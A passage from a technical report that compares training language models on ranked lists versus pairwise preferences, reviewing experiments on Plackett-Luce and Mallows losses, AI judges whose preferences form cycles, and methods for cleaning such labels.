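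Removing duplicates from the lists doesn't help methods that use a response's probability under the language model as its score. Xu and colleagues show this for inclusive learning, which aims to make a model's responses reflect the range of raters' preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40 per cent prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. For the model to match these preferences in pairwise comparisons, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. The two ideas' total probabilities are then in a ratio of 15 to 100, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13 per cent of the time.

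A model with several types of rater can handle duplicates without removing them. In the pet example, it would have one type that chooses "dog" and another that chooses evenly between "cat" and "feline". IIA holds within each type but not for the whole population, so the model can fit the three-way choices and still predict an even split between "dog" and "cat".

A developer can find such types from anonymous rankings only by keeping the lists whole. Splitting the lists into a shuffled set of pairs protects the scores from duplicates but discards evidence of which preferences occur together. Recording who gave each label preserves that evidence even after the developer splits the rankings.

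## Experiments that train on rankings instead of pairs

In most published experiments, models learn more from rankings than from pairs, but few of these experiments change only the loss. Often the model trained on rankings also gets more responses to each prompt, and which model scores higher can depend on the judge or on whether the researchers adjust for response length.

### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

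To test the loss alone, an experimenter trains one model on complete rankings and another on all the pairs those rankings imply. The following must be the same for both:

- the prompts, the responses and the rankings
- the number of updates, and the number of rankings behind each update
- the effort spent on tuning settings such as the learning rate
- the test labels, which should not come from whatever produced the training rankings

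Both versions also need several training runs, because the same method can vary between runs by more than the two losses differ.

Whether a developer should ask raters for rankings at all is a separate question. Answering it requires comparing rankings with pairwise labels collected on the same budget. Raters take longer to read a list of five responses than a pair, so using the same number of prompts for each would not make the budgets equal.

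Theory predicts a small effect. If raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, both losses lead to the same scores with enough data. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this result to analyse a method that ranks comparisons by how strong the preference is. By the formula given earlier, a developer who splits rankings of five equally good responses into pairs needs about 9 per cent more rankings to match the accuracy of training on whole rankings. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues also favoured fitting whole rankings jointly.

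Five papers from 2025 and 2026 provide most of the evidence. Three trained language models on responses to prompts from UltraFeedback. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) trained rewards for simulated robot arms on rankings of camera images. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe videos, using captions to which an AI model had added errors one at a time.

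| Study | Source of the rankings | Items per list | Pairwise baseline | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | Reward model's scores, sorted | 5 | Best against worst, or 7 pairs per list | No spread across runs |
| Haldar and colleagues | Reward model's scores, sorted | 5 | All 10 pairs | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | UltraFeedback's ratings, sorted | 4 | Chosen against rejected | No spread across runs |
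| Katkuri and colleagues | AI judge ranking images directly | 3 to 5 | All pairs | 5 |
| Blume and colleagues | Number of errors added | A whole chain | Top two captions | No spread across runs |

No human raters ranked the training items in any of the five.

### Agreement with held-out rankings

Haldar and colleagues ran the best-matched test on language models. Five model configurations of different strength each answered 4,000 prompts, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the answers. After filtering, 1,675 rankings remained for training and 369 for testing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with DPO on all ten pairs from each ranking, and with PL-DPO on the whole ranking. Each DPO update used 160 pairs, and each PL-DPO update used 16 rankings, which imply 160 pairs, so both methods made about 105 updates from the same amount of data.

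The experiments measured success by the Spearman correlation between the trained model's ranking of the responses and the reward model's ranking. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 on average when they are unrelated.

| Model | Before training | DPO on all pairs | PL-DPO | Better of two f-RPO versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
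| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

PL-DPO beat training on split pairs at every model size. Over five runs, the gap was about six times its standard error for the smallest and largest models, but less than one standard error for the middle one. The standard errors account for variation between runs, but not for the choice of the 369 test prompts.

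The gap is small in practical terms. The 7B model ordered 67.9 per cent of test pairs correctly before training and 68.5 per cent after PL-DPO. The paper doesn't give this figure for split pairs, but a correlation of 0.448 suggests about 68.3 per cent, which would make the listwise loss's gain over split pairs roughly 0.2 percentage points. A similar estimate for the 0.5B model gives a gain of about half a point.

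The test is also limited because its rankings came from the same reward model as the training rankings, so the result shows how well each loss trains a model to match that reward model, not human preferences. The researchers ordered responses by average log-probability per token, even though both losses train the ratio between the new and original models' probabilities.

Wu and colleagues found less consistent differences when they used Kendall's τ to compare trained models' orders with held-out UltraFeedback rankings of four responses. On Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce had a τ of 0.362, against 0.316 for pairwise DPO, so the share of pairs it ordered correctly was 2.3 percentage points higher. On Qwen3-0.6B, it did slightly worse than DPO, with 0.288 against 0.298.

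Differences the size of the second one are hard to interpret without repeated runs. The paper gives two values, 0.284 and 0.261, for what appears to be the same robust Plackett-Luce setting on Qwen3-0.6B with clean labels. The baseline may also have had fewer labels, since a list of four has six pairs and a single chosen-rejected comparison uses only one.

The same paper also reports a test with labels from a different source. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 61.1 to 61.2 per cent for the small model and from 60.9 to 62.0 per cent for the large one. The large model improved on ordinary chat questions, from 90.5 to 93.3 per cent, but got worse on difficult ones, from 46.5 to 45.0 per cent.

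### Listwise losses that are sums over pairs

The largest gains in the table above belong to f-RPO, which contrasts high-ranked with low-ranked responses. But f-RPO does not need the list as a whole. For each response i, the weights q_ij add up to 1, so the version of the loss described earlier can be rewritten as

loss = ½ Σ w_i q_ij [σ(g_j) − σ(g_i)], over all pairs in which i ranks above j

Each term is f-RPO's loss for a single pair, multiplied by a weight. The other version splits in the same way. Training on the complete ranking is therefore identical to training on its weighted pairs. The advantage over DPO must come from the shape of the pairwise loss, the weights, or both.

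The weights favour pairs that are far apart in the ranking. With five responses, the four pairs that include the lowest-ranked response receive 54 per cent of the weight, compared with 40 per cent if all pairs counted equally. Before filtering, the weakest of the five generators wrote the lowest-ranked response 80 per cent of the time. Much of f-RPO's training therefore consisted of distinguishing that generator's responses from the others.

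The Mallows loss of Tang and Feng is also a sum over pairs, as are the ranking losses in RRHF (2023) and LiPO (2024). Plackett-Luce and set-level losses are not sums over pairs, because some of their terms depend on three or more scores at once.

Wu and colleagues cite PRO and LiPO as evidence that a model learns more from the order of several responses than from isolated pairs. That contrast is as much about the number of labels as about the loss. For example, Listwise Reward Estimation, a 2024 method for learning rewards from recorded behaviour, builds ranked lists from pairwise comparisons and then trains on pairs taken from those lists, so any benefit comes from the additional pairs that the lists imply.

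Tang and Feng also use RRHF as a baseline in their experiments, where it has a length-adjusted win rate of 31.0 per cent, against 41.2 per cent for DPO. But they report identical AlpacaEval figures for RRHF and SLiC-HF, including the standard errors, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake.

### Win rates after training

Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and had GPT-4.1-mini compare its answers with those of older GPT-4 models. On Arena-Hard, they used GPT-5-mini as a second judge for most methods.

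| Training | Responses used | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| DPO, seven pairs | 5 | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | – |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 5 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows, best against worst | 2 | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
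| Mallows, top two | 5 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The second and third rows use the same labels. A ranking of only the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, four won by the top response and three by the runner-up. Plackett-Luce beat DPO on these pairs by 6 to 9 points, far more than theory would predict from the loss alone.

Overtraining is a more likely explanation. Training took 11.5 hours with seven pairs per prompt and 1.5 hours with one, which suggests that each pair was a separate training example. The model would then have been trained on each response several times, with about seven times as many updates. InstructGPT's developers had the same problem and solved it by averaging the loss over all the pairs from a prompt. It also seems unlikely that six more correct labels per prompt would lower the length-adjusted win rate by 8 points if the amount of training were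 right.

Handling the pairs this way would also have removed most of the difference in training time, since Plackett-Luce took only 3.5 hours on the same responses.

Much of the improvement in the Mallows rows comes from changing the loss, which doesn't require a list. On AlpacaEval without the length adjustment, Mallows with the top two had a win rate 12.8 points higher than ordinary DPO. Changing the loss while keeping the same single pair accounts for 8.5 of those points. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, it accounts for 3.9 of 4.6 points.

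Length explains much of the remaining difference. After adjustment for length, Mallows with the top two led DPO by only 0.7 points, with standard errors of about 0.3 on each figure, and Plackett-Luce trailed DPO by 1.1 points. Within the Mallows method, training on the list instead of a single pair raised the adjusted win rate from 39.3 to 42.0 per cent. But when GPT-5-mini judged the outputs, the version trained on a single pair led by 27.4 to 25.8 per cent, although the confidence intervals overlap.

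Results on other models were mixed. Mallows with the top two had a lower length-adjusted win rate than DPO on Gemma-2-9B (55.6 against 58.0 per cent) but a higher one on Mistral-7B (29.6 against 23.3 per cent). The Mistral result is the strongest length-adjusted result for lists, but the two methods differ in both the number of responses (five against two) and the loss. The methods were level on Arena-Hard when used with Mistral.

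Ranking more of the responses made little difference. With five responses per list and the Mallows loss, the adjusted win rate on Llama was 39.2 per cent when the label gave only the winner, 42.0 per cent for the top two, 41.1 per cent for the top three and 39.9 per cent for the complete order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge and therefore noisier. With Plackett-Luce, labelling only the winner did slightly better than ranking the top two (41.3 against 40.1 per cent).

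Wu and colleagues also tested longer lists in online training, where the current language model writes the responses and a fixed reward model ranks them. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Using four responses per prompt instead of two lowered the trained model's win rate from 7.8 to 5.9 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B and from 25.0 to 23.8 per cent on Qwen3-8B.

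Correcting for wrong rankings improved these results, but much of the improvement did not require longer lists. With the best correction for each model, the small model won 10.5 per cent of comparisons using four responses and 10.2 per cent using two. The large model won 28.9 per cent using four and 27.7 per cent using two.

Haldar and colleagues report win rates only for methods trained on rankings, so those figures can't show whether rankings work better than pairs. They do show large differences among listwise losses. On Llama-3.2-3B, one version of f-RPO beat the original model 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for PL-DPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, PL-DPO won only 48.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the original model. The researchers instructed the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, but they did not adjust the win rates for length.

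### Ranked captions

Blume and colleagues avoided some of these problems by constructing the order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a detailed caption for each video, then repeatedly added a new error while keeping the earlier ones, so the fourth caption has three errors. Because the captions in a chain keep the same structure and a similar length, a model can't learn the order by preferring longer text.

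They trained PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 8,000 chains from each of two video collections. DPO used the top two captions in each chain. MPO contrasted the best caption with all the others, ignoring their order, and Plackett-Luce used the complete chain. Claude then marked new captions from 1 to 10. These are the marks for one collection:

| Model and training | Relevance | Descriptiveness | Order of events |
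|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionLM, DPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.78 |
| PerceptionLM, MPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.80 |
| PerceptionLM, hinge loss on all pairs | 7.58 | 7.72 | 7.88 |
| PerceptionLM, Plackett-Luce | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, DPO | 7.33 | 7.25 | 7.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MPO | 7.35 | 7.27 | 7.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hinge loss on all pairs | 7.34 | 7.36 | 7.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Plackett-Luce | 7.46 | 7.40 | 7.75 |

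MPO scored about the same as DPO even though it was trained on every caption, so additional captions alone did not help much. Their order seems to have mattered here, unlike in the Llama experiments, where picking only the winner from five responses worked about as well as ranking the top two.

The hinge loss adds a penalty for every pair in the wrong order, as RRHF does. With the same chains as Plackett-Luce, it produced most or all of the improvement in descriptiveness but almost none of the improvement in relevance. Each loss scored higher on the order of events for one model. The differences are at most 0.12 on a ten-point scale, and without repeated runs it is unclear how many would recur.

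Human judges gave weaker support for Plackett-Luce. They compared captions for 100 videos and preferred it to DPO 56 per cent of the time and to MPO 53 per cent of the time. If each video received one vote and two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 would occur about 27 per cent of the time.

The advantage also depended on which parts of the model were trainable. With the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL frozen, Plackett-Luce scored 7.34 for relevance and DPO 7.33. DPO may also have been at a disadvantage because the two captions in each of its pairs differed by only one error. A baseline trained on all pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss would have been a fairer comparison.

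### Robot rewards

Katkuri and colleagues included that baseline. In their simulation, a robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked images from the robot's attempts by progress, three to five at a time. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings, either with Plackett-Luce or by splitting each ranking into all its pairs, and trained the robot on the resulting reward.

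Each method used four ranking requests per round for 182 rounds. The table shows the robot's success rate after training, averaged over five runs.

| Images per ranking | Loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
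| 5 | Split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Split pairs did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine comparisons, averaging 54 per cent against 52 per cent. The paper emphasises the button task with five images, where Plackett-Luce won by 19 points. That difference has a p-value of 0.045 on its own, but 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons.

This null result doesn't rule out a useful difference between the two methods. The standard errors on individual success rates were as high as 22 points, so five runs could not detect an effect of a few points. The methods also did not train on identical rankings, because each robot collected new images while following its own reward and the data diverged after the early rounds.

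Asking for single pairs worked about as well as asking for lists. With four pairs per round, the robot succeeded 89, 39 and 38 per cent of the time on the three tasks, an average of 55 per cent. Lists of three to five images implied three to ten times as many labels for the same number of requests, but did not raise the average.

Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh obtained a stronger result in favour of splitting rankings into pairs, with a Bradley-Terry method running faster and performing better than Plackett-Luce on the same ranking feedback.

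### Reproducibility of the learned scores

None of the five papers measures whether a reward model would order responses the same way if it were retrained on new labels. A direct test would collect two independent sets of labels for the same responses, train a model on each, and compare how the two models order new responses. Running this test once with pairs and once with rankings would show which gives the more reproducible reward.

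In the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, the correlation with the reward model's order varied about as much between repeated runs on the same labels for PL-DPO as for DPO. The standard errors were 0.0017 for PL-DPO and 0.0014 for DPO with the smallest model, and 0.0006 and 0.0005 with the largest. Two runs could also have the same correlation but order individual responses differently.

Wu and colleagues came closer by deliberately damaging the training labels. In one test they swapped the two neighbouring responses with the most similar ratings. In another they moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They then measured τ against undamaged rankings:

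| Training labels | Qwen3-0.6B, pairs | Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett-Luce | Qwen3-8B, pairs | Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Close neighbours swapped in 40% | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.348 |
| Close neighbours swapped in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.302 | 0.321 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

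Plackett-Luce was not consistently more stable than pairwise training. When the researchers swapped close neighbours in every list, it lost slightly more on both models. When 40 per cent of lists had the wrong response on top, it lost less on the small model and more on the large one.

Training with the Plackett-Luce loss held up better than the pairwise baseline when every list had the wrong response on top, although both methods performed poorly. This may be because the full list still contains correct pairs. If the last of four responses is moved to first place, three of the six implied pairs remain correct. A baseline that only compares the supposed best response with one other would miss those three, but splitting the whole ranking into pairs would keep them. This result therefore doesn't show that the Plackett-Luce loss is needed.

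### Training data with no cycles to remove

Most of these experiments used source data that contained no cycles, so they could not have shown that rankings help by removing cycles. Sorted scores and ratings always form an order, and so do captions with increasing numbers of errors.

Filtering further increased the contrast with ordinary labels. Haldar and colleagues removed the 41 per cent of complete lists in which two neighbouring scores were less than 0.5 apart. These lists included many of the close calls on which a judge comparing pairs would be most likely to produce a cycle.

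The robot experiment used an AI judge that might have given cyclic answers to separate questions. But the pairwise version drew two images at random from a pool that grew to as many as 100,000, so the judge almost never compared all three pairs in a triple, and any cycles in its preferences would have gone unnoticed.

To test whether removing cycles helps, an experimenter would need a judge to compare every pair of responses separately and also rank the complete list. Training one model on the separate comparisons and another on the pairs implied by the ranking, both with the Bradley-Terry loss, would show the effect of the label format. Training a third model on the same ranking with the Plackett-Luce loss would show the additional effect of changing the loss. The test labels would have to include both separate comparisons and rankings.

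### How much of the gain remains

For language models, the best estimate is that training with the Plackett-Luce loss, instead of splitting rankings into pairs, raises the share of correctly ordered pairs by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. This estimate comes from one matched experiment with widely spaced responses, and the result for one of its three models was within the noise. The robot experiment found no reliable advantage. A gain this small is compatible with the theory, and changing the pairwise loss or the weights on the pairs can easily have a larger effect.

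Using more responses per prompt may bring a larger benefit. Llama trained with the Mallows loss gained 2.6 points in length-adjusted win rate when the loss used the top two of five responses instead of a single pair, but the gain did not replicate with another judge on another benchmark. Developers can use the extra responses with either kind of loss if they keep the pairs from each prompt together during training.

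## Cleaning cyclic labels, and ranking by AI judges during training

An AI judge can compare every pair of responses while a language model trains, so any cycles in its preferences directly affect the reward. Developers can delete the cycles before computing the reward, or avoid them by asking the judge to rank all the responses in one list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried both methods in *Taming the Judge*, which they later revised as *Voting with the Graph*. The training results below come from the revised version.

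### The training loop

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 Chinese and English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acted as the judge. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model in training writes a group of responses to each prompt.
2. The judge compares every pair of responses and picks a winner or declares a tie.
3. An algorithm deletes enough of these preferences to break every cycle.
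4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining preferences.
5. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely.

They compared this with three simpler rewards. In the first, the judge scores each response separately from 1 to 10. In the second, it ranks the whole group, and a response with k others above it in a group of G gets a reward of 1 − 2k/(G − 1). The third uses each response's win rate in the raw pairwise comparisons, with any cycles left in. For five responses, the judge needs five prompts to score them, one to rank them and at least ten to compare them in pairs.

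A ranking of five responses gives rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Pairwise preferences that form the same ranking give 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and GRPO normalizes both sets to the same advantages. Training therefore differs between the two formats only when the judge's pairwise preferences don't match its ranking.

### Breaking a cycle among five responses

Suppose the judge compares five responses, declares a tie between B and D, and picks a winner in the other nine pairs:

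| Response | Beats | Loses to | Wins minus losses | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | E | 2 | 3 |
| B | C, E | A | 1 | 1 |
| C | D, E | A, B | 0 | 0 |
| D | E | A, C | −1 | −1 |
| E | A | B, C, D | −2 | −3 |

The algorithm draws an arrow from each winner to the loser, then orders the responses, here by wins minus losses. Eight arrows point down the order A, B, C, D, E. The arrow from E to A points up and creates three cycles, each made up of A, E and one of B, C or D. Deleting that arrow removes every cycle and gives the rewards in the last column.

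GRPO's rescaling removes much of the change. A's reward rises from 1.41 to 1.50 and B's falls from 0.71 to 0.50, but the order stays the same. If the judge's preferences contain no cycle, the algorithm deletes nothing.

A cycle of only three responses, A over B, B over C and C over A, is harder to handle. The raw rewards are equal, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. Deleting any one arrow breaks the cycle, but each choice produces a different ranking. If the algorithm deletes the arrow from C to A, the rescaled rewards become 1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C, a strong preference that the judge's answers don't support. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is worse at separating errors from correct labels in groups of three.

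### Scores after training

On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 judging the trained models, Qwen3-14B scored 48.4 per cent after training on separate marks, 49.4 per cent after training on lists, 51.6 per cent after training on raw pairwise win rates and 52.9 per cent after training on cleaned pairs. The order was less clear on MT-Bench, where separate marks sometimes did best.

The researchers also tried other ways of turning the same kind of pairwise judgments into rewards. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

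| Reward from pairwise judgments | Arena-Hard overall | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 49.0 ± 1.6 | 58.8 ± 1.3 |
| Plackett-Luce scores | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 50.0 ± 1.6 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.2 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| Random arrow deleted from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 49.8 ± 1.8 | 58.4 ± 1.6 |
| Random arrow reversed in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 | 50.9 ± 1.4 | 57.0 ± 1.2 |
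| Cleaned pairs | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 53.2 ± 1.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

Fitting Plackett-Luce scores did no better than counting wins. On pairwise data, Plackett-Luce is the same model as Bradley-Terry, which also orders these responses by their number of wins.

Cleaned pairs beat raw win rates by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. With five runs of each, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

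The HodgeRank result is another reason to doubt this gap. When the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank's score for a response is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. If a tie counts as half a win, this score and the raw win rate give the same reward after GRPO's rescaling. HodgeRank deletes no cycles, yet training with it scored 0.9 points higher than training with raw win rates and only 0.4 points lower than training with cleaned pairs. Chance or a different treatment of ties could explain most of the apparent benefit of cleaning.

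### Fewer cycles, lower accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured the share of prompts in RewardBench 2 for which the judge's preferences contain at least one cycle. Each prompt has one better and three worse responses. They report a rate of 5 to 9 per cent in one place, and up to 6.7 per cent, with an average of 4.9 per cent, in another. The two versions of the paper tested different judges, which may explain the difference.

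A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random, without declaring ties, would produce a cycle for 62.5 per cent of prompts with four responses. If there are no ties and 6.7 per cent of prompts have a cycle, then between 1.7 and 3.3 per cent of triples are cyclic, which is within the range of the judges in the summary study described earlier.

The researchers then gave Qwen3-32B four sets of instructions and trained models on the results. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the response that people preferred, so a tie counts as a mistake.

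| Instructions to the judge | Prompts with a cycle | Accuracy | Arena-Hard, raw pairs | Arena-Hard, cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weighted criteria | 6.7% | 85.7% | 50.6 ± 1.5 | 51.8 ± 0.9 |
| Four criteria, pick a winner if possible | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 51.4 ± 1.1 |
| Same four criteria, tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.6 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| Short, prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 ± 0.7 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

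The instructions that produced the fewest cycles also produced the lowest accuracy. The second and third sets of instructions differ mainly in their advice on ties. Telling the judge to declare a tie when in doubt removed more than half of the cycles, because a tie adds no arrow to the graph, but it also removed some correct preferences. In the first version of the paper, the judge with the fewest cycles, DeepSeek-V3.1, also had poor accuracy.

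Lower accuracy didn't make the judge worse for training. With raw pairs, the cautious instructions gave the highest score of the four. They beat the otherwise similar second set by 1.4 points, slightly more than cleaning added to that set's score.

Cleaning improved the score under all four sets of instructions, by 1.2 points on average. If all the runs were independent, this is more than three times its standard error, so the advantage over raw win rates is probably real. It could come from deleting cycles or from how each method counts ties. The main results supposedly used the first set of instructions, but their scores for raw and cleaned pairs are both about a point higher than in this table.

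When the judge ranked lists, its instructions used the same four criteria as in the second and third rows and discouraged ties. The second row is therefore the closest match to the list setup, and raw pairs scored 50.2 per cent there, only 0.8 points above lists. Lists showed no advantage in this experiment, but it doesn't firmly establish that pairs are better.

### Ranking translations as a group

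*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from letting a judge see all the candidates at once when training on translation with GRPO. A judge that scores translations separately often gives several of them the top score. If every translation in a group gets the same score, the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

Across six test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro ordered 56.2 per cent of pairs correctly when it scored translations separately and 70.1 per cent when it ranked them together. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, since equal scores count as a mistake whenever the reference ranks one translation above the other.

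The researchers also trained a group-ranking judge, which writes an analysis, a ranking and scores that follow the ranking. It ordered 64.4 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model. Its lead came entirely from one test set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where it scored 73.9 per cent and the Bradley-Terry model scored 58.8 per cent. On the other five test sets, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 62.8 per cent and the judge 62.5 per cent.

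Each item in that difficult set has only two translations, one by a human expert and one by a machine. The result therefore supports judging translations side by side and reasoning about them, but it is not evidence that lists work better than pairs.

Scores from a group-ranking judge also have no fixed scale. They can't form a cycle within one group, but the judge may rank A above B in one group and B above A in another.

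### Whether cycles are random errors

The case for cleaning in *Taming the Judge* rests on the simple error model described earlier, in which each comparison is right with the same probability p. Under this model, a wrong arrow between distant responses tends to be part of many cycles. If the two responses are d places apart, there are d − 1 responses between them. Each of these completes a cycle with the wrong arrow when its own two comparisons are right, which has probability p². The expected number of such cycles is

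(d − 1)p²

A correct arrow can be part of a cycle only if the judge made a mistake elsewhere. In a group of n responses, the expected number of three-way cycles that include it is at most

(n − 2)p(1 − p)

If the wrong arrow runs from the worst response to the best, d − 1 equals n − 2 and the ratio is at least p/(1 − p), or nine to one at p = 0.9.

The argument fails for mistakes between neighbouring responses, where d = 1 and the first expression is zero. Cleaning misses many of these mistakes, which are the most common kind if close responses are harder to tell apart.

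The researchers tested the method on simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses, with p between 0.7 and 0.9. On average, 85 per cent of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all arrows. The share was lower in smaller groups, at 76 per cent for eight responses. The simulations used the same error model as the theory, so they don't test whether real judges make errors this way.

Most of the judge's mistakes seem to be of a different kind. With the first set of instructions, it was wrong in 14.3 per cent of comparisons. If those errors had been independent and equally likely for every pair, about 34 per cent of prompts would have had a cycle. Only 6.7 per cent did, which under the same assumptions corresponds to an error rate of about 2.3 per cent. Ties explain part of the gap because they count as mistakes but add no arrows. The rest probably includes mistakes between close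 responses and consistent biases, neither of which cleaning can detect.

The researchers treat the poor result from reversing random arrows as further evidence that cycles come from random errors. But reversal scored only 0.6 points lower than random deletion, a difference about the size of the standard error, and reversing a random arrow could do harm whatever caused the cycle.

### Cleaning labels before training a judge

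Developers can also clean a fixed set of labels before training on it. In ELSPR, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 language models to produce labels for training a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They first found groups of responses connected by cycles, meaning that a chain of preferences led from each response to every other. They then ranked the responses in each group by number of wins and kept only the labels that agreed with this ranking, which removed about 20 per cent of the data.

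Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, went further with a method called REPAIR. It scores each response by its wins minus losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranks the responses by score. It then replaces the original labels with all the pairs the ranking implies, including pairs no rater compared. The team used human comparisons of summaries to train Llama-3-8B as a judge.

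The original labels had too few cycles for a useful test. Of the samples of five summaries, 98.4 per cent had no cycle, partly because raters had compared few of the possible pairs. The researchers therefore reversed 10 per cent of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6 per cent. REPAIR then expanded 14,800 labels to 30,900. The table also includes a second test that used only as many repaired labels as there were original labels.

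| Method | Measure of consistency | Consistency without cleaning | Consistency with cleaning | Human agreement without cleaning | Human agreement with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSPR | Responses in a cyclic group (lower is better) | 64.3% | 50.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| REPAIR, all labels | Sets of five with no cycle (higher is better) | 91.9% | 95.4% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| REPAIR, equal number of labels | Sets of five with no cycle (higher is better) | 92.4% | 96.3% | 71.3% | 69.1% |

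Cleaning made the judges more consistent in all three tests but hardly changed how often they agreed with people. ELSPR's gain of 0.6 points is about four of its 650 test questions. REPAIR's loss of 2.2 points could also be chance, since the test used only 200 prompts. The REPAIR experiment should have favoured cleaning, because the researchers had added the kind of random error that cleaning removes.

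ELSPR's high cyclic rates can't be compared with the other rates in this report. One cycle can place many responses in the same group, and the measure treats a tie as two arrows in opposite directions. A judge who ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C therefore counts as intransitive.

Removing 20 per cent of the labels at random had almost no effect on this measure, so the improvement depends on which labels ELSPR removes. But it may not depend on removing cycles, because ELSPR removed at least one of the two contradictory labels whenever Qwen2.5-Max changed its choice when the two responses swapped places. The smaller judge may instead have learned to be less sensitive to the order of the responses, which would also lower the measure. It became more consistent than its teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, but agreed with people less often (67.1 against 68.9 per cent).

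Consistency can still be useful in itself. Sorting algorithms save comparisons by assuming transitivity, so one inconsistent answer can misplace several items. In a test on search results, REPAIR raised the correlation between the judge's sorted list and the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61, although accuracy on individual pairs rose only from 74.7 to 75.0 per cent. The reference ranking came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so this result does not measure agreement with people.

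### Checking labels against human judgments

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned labels by checking them against reward models instead of looking for cycles. They started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. One of their filters keeps a label only if two conditions hold:

- It agrees with a "gold" reward model trained on labels that people had verified.
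- It also agrees with either a group of AI judges or the best reward model trained so far.

This filter removes cycles as a side effect, because the gold model's scores contradict at least one label in any cycle.

People agreed with 86 per cent of the labels that the two reward models approved, and with 92 per cent of the reversed versions of labels they rejected. Two older reward models did much worse as filters, with 71 per cent agreement on the labels they kept and 60 per cent on the reversed ones. All of these filters enforce a consistent order, so the difference comes from how well that order matches human judgment.

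In another experiment, filtering with AI judges alone raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Human filtering worked best when annotators could check answers with search engines and other tools.

### Preferences that cleaning can erase

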